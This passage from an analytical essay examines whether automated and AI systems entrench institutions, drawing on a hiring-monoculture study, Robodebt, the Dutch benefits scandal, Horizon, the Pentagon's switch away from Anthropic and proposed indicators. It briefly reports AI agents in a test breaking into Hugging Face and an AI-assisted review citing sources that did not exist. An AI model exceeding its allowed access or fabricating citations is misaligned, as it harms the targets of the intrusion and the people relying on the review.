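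Some companies used exactly the same model, so anyone who applied to two of them got the same score twice. This rarely happened; much more often, the models differed but relied on the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether employers were rejecting the same people by comparing the results with what independent decisions would produce. If three firms independently reject 40, 50 and 60 per cent of applicants, someone who applies to all three has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them. If more than 12 per cent of such applicants are rejected by all three, the firms' rejections overlap more than chance would produce.

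The overlap was large. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, compared with about 3 per cent if the four decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 on the same rough calculation. However, only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 per cent amounts to about 21 people. Of all applicants, 84 per cent applied just once.

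Hiring software can also be tested by running the same applicants through models for different jobs, which would be impossible with human recruiters. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, though possibly for jobs in other countries. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

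Bommasani and colleagues found no such overlap in an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and others, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. But Kline's team deliberately made its invented applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent employers would often reject the same people even if they shared no software. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, and one of them, Sarah Bana, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that their paper contains no causal evidence.

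Their finding about race bears more directly on link 4. The vendor's own researchers had pooled all its positions and found no disparity large enough to concern US regulators. The pooled rates are similar, at 58.3 per cent for white applicants and 52.5 per cent for Black applicants. But US guidelines judge each job separately, and regulators may investigate if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. By that test, 10.6 per cent of positions disadvantaged Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black people's applications went to those positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that high rates for warehouse jobs can hide low rates for jobs in finance, so an auditor who checks only the pooled rates can miss an error even when those rates are accurate.

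The results come from one vendor and from games, so they may not apply to the language models that now read CVs, although Kim and colleagues found correlated errors in such models too.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from people on benefits because of a simple averaging calculation. From July 2015, the government took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. The government treated her as owing a debt unless she could produce evidence that she didn't. The invented city's scorer makes a similar mistake about seasonal workers.

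Lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and the wider package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). By Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that the method was unlawful, The Canberra Times reports. The scheme continued despite this and other rulings to the same effect.

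Many Australian institutions could have stopped the Robodebt scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Ombudsman had separate authority but relied on the department under investigation for the facts, so the investigation added little institutional diversity.

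Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases that led the government to ask its chief legal adviser about averaging. In September 2019 he advised that aspects of it broke the law, and the government abandoned the method that November. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million.

The robodebt scheme gave ministers and officials a large projected saving, which turned into a loss. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That appears to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts that nobody had paid, so refunds and settlements come to roughly A$1.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first individually assessed payments should arrive in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

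### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Of the four public failures described here, only the Dutch case involved machine learning, and much of the harm did not depend on it. The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. If a signature was missing or a small contribution was unpaid, the tax office could demand back everything a family had received. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that officials had to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks, which gave them a reason to pursue people whether or not they were guilty.

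The tax office added a machine-learning model in April 2013. It gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1 and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the staff saw neither the score nor the reason for it. Having no Dutch nationality raised the score, partly because employees believed such applicants made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned this in 2013.

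As the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, nationality became less useful for predicting errors, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Learning from data had weakened an assumption that people had built into it, but this took five years. The Dutch privacy regulator later ruled that using nationality had been unlawful discrimination.

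Parents, their lawyers and a few members of parliament pressed the case, and the broadcaster RTL brought it to wide attention in 2018. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had long upheld. The office stopped using the model the next month, though this was because it needed its staff to handle a backlog of objections and complaints. The government resigned in January 2021.

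Tens of thousands of parents suffered, but the exact number is disputed. Dutch News (2024) reports that 68,376 people came forward and that 33,335 had passed a first check by January 2024. The newspaper NRC later reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

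*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, blames parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. It describes budget cuts that made service worse and then encouraged officials to look for more fraud, which closely fits links 1 and 3. It also warns that the underlying patterns remain. Security Management gives this warning some support, reporting that the privacy regulator found other Dutch agencies still using poorly founded algorithms in 2023.

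### Horizon and the 2020 exam grades

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu that used no machine learning. Faults in Horizon made money seem to be missing from branches, and the subpostmasters who ran them had to make up the difference. Subpostmasters reported unexplained losses from 2000 onwards, but the Post Office often told them that nobody else had the problem.

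Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself prosecuted many of these cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters could hardly do that without access to Fujitsu's records. The Post Office collected the supposed losses and protected its reputation, while Fujitsu kept a valuable contract.

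A group of 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates won in the High Court in 2019. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, a few months after a television drama caused public outrage. In July 2025, the public inquiry reported in the first volume of its final report that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The false accusations had stopped by then, but the Post Office still ran its branches on Horizon because its own replacement was late and over budget.

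England's 2020 exam grades are an example of a government quickly reversing course. The pandemic had cancelled the exams, so teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical formula, also without machine learning, then gave each school a set of grades based largely on its recent results and assigned them to pupils by rank. An excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a deserved top grade. Very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which helped private schools.

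A parliamentary committee warned in July about possible unfairness. Nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades published on 13 August were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and Scotland had already withdrawn similar results. On 17 August, the government restored the teachers' grades. This abandoned the exam regulator's aim of keeping grades comparable with other years. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent.

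### Why one reversal took days and another took decades

| System | Start | Early warning | Main reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | August 2020 | July 2020 | August 2020 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 |
| Dutch benefit | 2005; model added in 2013 | 2013, about the model | 2019 |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2000 | 2019 in court; 2024 in parliament |

The length of these delays had little to do with how advanced the technology was. The longest delay involved accounting software, and the shortest involved a formula more complicated than Robodebt's.

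Visibility made a large difference. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. A subpostmaster with a shortfall, or a parent with a repayment demand, usually dealt with the institution alone and often felt ashamed. Pupils also had the support of parents of every class and income, whereas people on benefits had much less political influence.

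The government also had an alternative ready, because it had already collected the teachers' grades. They served the same purpose as the leftover seed after the corn blight. University places were filling up, so the harm from each day of delay was obvious.

Delay made it harder for the Post Office to reverse course. Each new conviction was another reason not to admit that the evidence might be unsound, since an admission would cast doubt on all the earlier ones. The models of increasing returns do not include this mechanism. An institution can become entrenched because the harm it has already done makes its errors harder to admit, even if its staff still have the skills to change course.

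That weakens these cases as evidence for the full chain of gradual lock-in. They support link 1, since most of the institutions were pursuing money or a numerical target, and they show institutions seriously failing to correct course. But in most of them, people concealed or ignored what others already knew. The loss of slack and skill, which the hypothesis treats as central, is clearest in the Dutch budget cuts. All four cases also ended, so they show entrenchment rather than permanent lock-in.

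### More recent cases

Cases from 2025 suggest that governments still make old mistakes with simple software. Australia's Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that officials had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments through an automated penalty system, because they had not added to it a discretion that parliament required in 2022. The consulting firm Deloitte then refunded part of its fee for a review of the same system, after an academic noticed that the review cited sources that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model to help write the review, so in this case AI damaged a check on the automated system rather than the system itself.

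Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 after travel records suggested they had left the country. Many had only been on holiday. Journalists exposed the problem that autumn, and the authority changed its checks within weeks. The families could easily show they were still in Britain, while Robodebt's victims often needed payslips from years earlier.

In a California court case, Derek Mobley says that AI screening tools made by the software company Workday helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025, a judge let him invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. If courts hold a vendor responsible, one ruling could correct a fault at thousands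 of employers, so a monoculture may occasionally make faults easier to fix.

Amsterdam tested a fraud model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate and adjusted it to remove a bias against foreigners, according to a 2025 account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead flagged Dutch citizens and women too often and worked no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. The city could do this easily because it still had its caseworkers, unlike the invented council after its second year.

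### Shared models and suppliers in finance

Banks and investors can harm one another by making the same mistake at the same time. In August 2007, several hedge funds trading by similar mathematical rules lost heavily within three days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one large fund's hurried selling lowered the value of shares the other funds also held, which made those funds sell too. Prices largely recovered on the fourth day.

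The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from major economies, is concerned that AI could make such episodes more likely. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that many firms could depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models, and that similar models could lead firms to trade in the same direction. In a follow-up report in October 2025, the Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked good data.

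In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent were using AI, and outside companies supplied a third of all uses. The three most common model providers made up 44 per cent of those that firms named, and the three most common cloud providers made up 73 per cent. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. In April 2025, the Bank warned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

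Investors who use the same AI model do not necessarily copy one another. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated a classic experiment on herding with language models in place of human traders (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. However, each AI trader in the experiment received different private information. If real firms feed the same public data to the same model, they could make the same trade without following one another.

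None of this shows that shared AI models have caused a financial crisis. Finance also differs from welfare in how quickly people notice errors. Fund managers see a loss by the evening, while loan officers may never find out that they wrongly refused a loan, because they can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### A conference that changed its rules

Institutions can also adapt before a failure becomes entrenched. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of the two editions before 2027. The 2027 programme committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the result.

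The committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee was therefore trying to preserve human understanding, which the old process took for granted because writing a good paper used to require it.

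STOC could act quickly because a committee sets new rules for each year's conference, and a bad rule can lapse the following year. Committee members also read the papers, so the people who noticed the problem had the authority to respond, whereas the benefits director mainly sees a savings figure.

It is too early to know whether the rules work. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the usual number, so reviewers still face a much heavier load. A video may also show only that an author has rehearsed an explanation. STOC is still a useful example of course correction because the committee changed a long-standing routine within one annual cycle and can change it again.

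### Failures that nobody has exposed

The public failures described here are all ones that somebody exposed, which biases any estimate of how long such failures last. If the failures of a system that began in 2021 take as long to expose as Horizon's did, the public will not learn the full story until the 2040s. A list compiled in 2026 can include only those recent failures that people discovered quickly, so it would make course correction seem to be getting faster even if its speed had not changed.

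Early accounts of a failure can also be wrong. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the case, and these documents led to the new settlement in 2026.

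Cases are useful for learning how a failure happened, including who was warned and how they responded, but they cannot show how often automated systems fail or whether those systems make more mistakes than the offices they replaced. For example, caseworkers also raised wrongful debts before Robodebt, but no royal commission counted them.

The hiring study avoids part of this problem because Bommasani and colleagues examined everyone one vendor screened, including people who never suspected anything was wrong. They could do this only because pymetrics agreed to share its records, and that agreement expired in December 2025.

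## Evidence on whether AI strengthens those already in power

The director of the invented benefits office gained standing from the fraud scorer and then bought a second licence. Link 2 is the claim that this happens widely. Showing that powerful people use AI doesn't establish it, because people can use a tool without gaining power from it. AI has to give them power they would otherwise lack, and for lock-in that power has to become hard to take away. Their use of AI is easy to document almost anywhere, but the best evidence that they gain power from it comes from Chinese police forces, and the evidence from elsewhere is much weaker. Lasting entrenchment is still a prediction, since few of these systems are much more than ten years old.

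### Protest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition and China's government strengthen each other. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, police purchases were 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so police seem to have been responding to unrest rather than preparing for it.

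Some other local change, such as rapid economic growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is not in itself a reason to buy facial recognition. They used software to search combinations of 18 weather measures for those that predicted unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was then 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That may be too high, because the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. Even this lower figure slightly exceeds the simple estimate, so the finding that unrest leads to purchases looks solid.

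It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues tested if the kinds of weather that usually lead to unrest had less effect in places where police already owned more facial recognition technology. Where police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the weather's effect was a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that police use was responsible rather than a general enthusiasm for technology. This result is less secure than the one about purchases, because its simplest version is only borderline statistically significant and the technology was not randomly assigned to prefectures.

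Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of their new recruits desk jobs. That leaves fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order to act against protesters.

The suppliers also gained. A company that won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The advantage was also about ten products when compared with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in areas with similar unrest. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced it to about four, which was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Beraja and colleagues consider that adjustment too strict, since the money is part of how a contract helps.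 Police suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues call the resulting loop "AI-tocracy", in which a regime buys AI that protects it and the purchases improve the AI. But the loop partly limits itself, because police who have suppressed unrest have less reason to buy more AI. The researchers did not test whether the newer software controls protest better than the older software, so the last step, from innovation back to stronger control, is an inference.

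All 344 prefectures in the study have the same national government, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries, such as those between oil states. The study gives good evidence that police gained power over local protesters. But it covers only one ruling party, the Chinese Communist Party, which had already ruled for more than 60 years when these purchases began, so it cannot show that the party would have fallen without them. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

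In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), political scientist Xu Xu found a related effect in an earlier Chinese programme of digital surveillance. Counties that adopted it spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' fear that rulers who depend less on people's consent will do less for them.

### Surveillance technology sold abroad

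The same team's *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which suppliers from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each to buy surveillance AI, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. But relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots, autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than mature democracies did. They were also more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern in years of unrest, and neither did autocracies' imports of other advanced technology.

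The data come largely from announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. American companies might hide sales to unpopular governments, but leaving out US exports gave very similar results.

Purchases of surveillance AI during unrest also coincided with weaker elections and other signs of democratic decline. In an article on interest.co.nz, the researchers attribute both the purchases and the decline to governments' pursuit of control, rather than concluding that the technology caused the decline. They also found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later. This is the closest thing to evidence of lasting entrenchment, but they call it only suggestive. A ruler determined to stay in power would probably buy more cameras and also resist reform in other ways.

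Most work on AI and democratic decline in established democracies is still argument rather than measurement. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. One is that a government that buys a general model also acquires its developer's rules about what the model will and won't do, so some authority passes from elected officials to a company. They do not measure how often this happens, but the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over such rules in 2026.

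### How long the Pentagon took to leave a supplier

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work at the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). One official recalled a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders grasped how much they relied on a single company. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

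On 27 February, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Removing Anthropic's technology was difficult partly because other companies had used it in their own products. Palantir's Maven, a platform that helps armed forces analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

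The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's tools by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC found that the department had stopped using the tools (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Leaving therefore took at most a little over seven months, or about five weeks longer than planned.

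That is very fast for public-sector computing. Britain's Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon more than five years after losing in court over it. The Pentagon had used Claude for a much shorter time, and almost everything favoured a quick exit. The president had ordered it, the budget was enormous, and several rivals were eager for the work. A council that wants to stop using its fraud scorer might have rival suppliers to choose from, but it would have none of the other advantages.

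The department also replaced one AI supplier with others rather than going back to working without AI. Its overall reliance on AI seems to have grown. In March, while Palantir was still removing Claude, the department reportedly decided to make Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the armed forces, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The episode is therefore evidence of how long it takes to change models, but not of how long it would take to bring back analysts.

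It is also unclear how much the change hindered users' work. Michael said military users liked the replacements better, but he was defending a move he had helped to lead. Another official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, but blamed restrictions on those systems, such as being unable to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

In one respect, the department successfully corrected course. Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals also began calling small AI companies. That increases the variety of suppliers, although some of those companies may build on the same few models.

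The dispute only partially supports Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. A developer's rules did limit what a government could do, but only until the government found other developers. If a customer can easily replace its vendor, the vendor's refusals do little to restrain the customer. Easier switching therefore does not protect the public as reliably as is usually assumed. It lets a city drop a bad scoring system, but also a vendor that refuses to suspend payments without human review.

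Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes two court rulings under different laws, the first largely against the government and the second in its favor. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, struck down one designation, and blocked the government-wide ban. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other vendors now know what a similar refusal might cost them.

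### Switching models and removing them

Private companies also switch models readily when they can save money. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record's account of the report, both start-ups and large companies have adopted these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

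The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Companies adopted them easily because an engineer can add a model to one product without asking anybody else. Removing a model from the whole economy would require finding every copy, including customised versions and those inside suppliers' products, and nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded it. However, the chairs are politicians who want to restrict these models, and forecasting a slow removal strengthens their case for acting early. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a single organisation could remove a model much faster if ordered to.

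Good open-weight models make it easier to leave any one vendor. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company that switched from a closed model to one of these would therefore give up only a few months of progress. Lock-in of the kind Arthur modelled is less likely with alternatives this good. A company that has downloaded a model also doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it.

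Being able to switch vendors easily does not make it easier to do without AI, and it could make organisations more willing to depend on it. The council in the invented city might have hesitated to dismiss 75 caseworkers if one vendor could then have raised its price at will. If three other models could do the same job, the council would lose that reason for caution, but the office would be no better able to cope if all the models misjudged seasonal workers. Easy switching between vendors is therefore weak evidence against lock-in unless somebody also measures how hard it would be to return the work to people.

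### Political money and political resistance

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to turn some of their profits into political influence, which would protect those profits. The industry has begun spending on politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

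These sums show what the donors want, but not whether they get it. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Effects were larger in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. A large fund might also work without persuading any voters, if politicians avoid a subject for fear that the fund will target them next, though this kind of influence leaves little evidence.

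The industry has also lost important fights. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies and investors had supported the moratorium. The vote shows that wealthy companies could fail to get what they wanted from a friendly government. But it took place before Leading the Future existed, so it is not evidence of how much influence the new money has.

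Resistance has grown since then. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cybersecurity test in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has decided the case yet. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law.

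The European Union has gone further, both in restricting AI and in delaying restrictions. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The same amendment postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who receives public benefits and who gets a job, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some of these duties will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. The delayed duties include human oversight and record-keeping, which would matter most to an office like the invented one. Supporters of the delay can reasonably say that companies needed workable standards before they could comply, but in the meantime offices can dismiss the people who would do the overseeing.

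These efforts are evidence that those who benefit from AI can still be challenged. But the efforts mostly concern dramatic or obvious harms, such as a break-in, a fake nude photograph or a future superintelligence. Visible harm gets the quickest response, as it did with Britain's exam grades, so a claimant who loses payments because of a seasonal job is unlikely to benefit much from these efforts soon.

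### Leaders who disagree about handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI industry leaders publicly debated whether humanity should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

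According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its story. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei also said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Statements like these are poor evidence of what the companies will do, because they compete with one another and each wants the public's trust. But the statements do show that critics are no longer the only ones who talk about handing decisions to AI systems, since some people who build the systems apparently favour it.

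Amodei's distinction is useful for a car but hard to apply to the benefits office. Suspending one payment is a task. But if a dozen cities suspend every payment that scores above 80, and few caseworkers remain who could overrule the scores, the software in effect sets part of each city's benefits policy. This could happen without any council voting for it, because each one only bought a tool for a task.

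## Indicators, and what would support or refute the claim

Counting the cities that use fraud-scoring software would not show whether any of them is locked in. Suppose two cities score every claim. One could switch the software off and have caseworkers processing claims at the old speed within a month. The other has dismissed most of its caseworkers and would need two years. A survey of AI use would record the same answer for both, even if claimants fared better under the software than under caseworkers.

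Much of the available data is of this kind. For example, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that the largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications in ten years. The filings indicate interest in AI, but a bank with many patents may find it easier to leave a supplier than a bank with none. The most informative test is to remove the system and see whether skill, variety and choice return. Hardly anybody has run that test on an institution, so for now most evidence has to come from indirect measures.

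### Ten things to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the proportion of popular culture that people create. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand their laws. This last indicator is weak, because tax law was hard to read long before large language models, and AI can now explain it.

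In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose measuring the power that technology companies, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. For each pair, they would record the resources one side has, how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what the influence costs each side. A vendor's power over the benefits office, for example, would include the $9 million the office must spend to leave. The index has not yet been used to measure anything, and its designers want a panel of experts to settle the details. They also warn against reducing power to a single number. This is sensible because a vendor might have great power over an office's costs and none over its rules.

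Sahoo lists five signs that a government is losing capacity. The most useful is falling tenure among experts who work on prevention, because personnel records already contain the data. Another, the ratio of human decision time to AI decision time, would worsen whenever the software became faster, even if the staff remained just as capable. The other three are weaker coordination between institutions, fewer challenges to AI recommendations, and policies that drift from what the public has endorsed.

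The Financial Stability Board's indicators are the most practical. They include how many critical services depend on one AI provider, how many firms use each popular model, and how rival models compare in price and performance. But fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Board's survey collect such data every year, and none collect it more often. Firms also disagree about definitions. If a bank modifies a model it bought, some would call the result a supplier's model and others the bank's own.

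The V-Dem Institute is the fullest source on democratic accountability. It combines thousands of experts' ratings of countries' elections, courts, media and other institutions.

Ten indicators, some of them from these proposals, cover the five links:

| Link | Indicator | Who has the data | Latest reading | For the claim | Against the claim | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI use, and the figure each buyer wants to raise | Buyers, regulators | 75% of British financial firms used AI in 2024 | Buyers keep systems that raise the figure while audited results get worse | Buyers drop such systems | Use reveals nothing about the cost of leaving |
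| 2 | Labour's share of income | National statistics offices | 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 | It falls most in industries that use most AI | It holds steady as AI spreads | Taxes, depreciation and definitions affect it |
| 2 | Supplier concentration | Financial regulators | Top three model providers made up 44% of those that British financial firms named in 2024 | It rises and customers stop switching | It falls, or customers switch freely | Several vendors may depend on one model |
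| 3 | Staff able to do the work without AI | Employers | No general figure | Unaided accuracy falls and stays low | It recovers with practice | Staff may try harder during a test |
| 3 | Diversity of ideas | Researchers | AI-based science papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics | Ideas stay alike after people stop using AI | Only wording converges | Papers that share any method may cluster |
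| 4 | Correlated errors | Vendors, auditors | About 0.65 between average models from different companies when rating CVs | Higher than among the people replaced | No higher | Mistakes in the "correct" answers inflate it |
| 4 | Overrides and successful appeals | Agencies, tribunals | No comparable figures across agencies | Staff miss errors that testers plant | Staff catch them | Few appeals may mean good decisions or discouraged claimants |
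| 5 | Time and cost to leave | Buyers, vendors | About seven months for the Pentagon to change supplier | Both grow with each renewal | Both stay low | The work may pass to another AI system, not to people |
| 5 | Time from first warning to reversal | Courts, inquiries | One month to about 19 years in four public failures | Longer than for similar failures without AI | No longer | Nobody can time a failure that is still hidden |
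| 5 | Democratic accountability | V-Dem Institute | 44 countries moving towards autocracy and 18 towards democracy in 2025 | Recoveries become rarer where governments rely on AI | Recoveries stay as common | The decline began before today's AI |

The data are best for links 1 and 2 and worst for whether staff could still do the work, which matters more to lock-in than almost anything else in the table.

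### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 per cent for over a century. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a much lower figure and says 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from different definitions rather than a sudden fall in workers' share.

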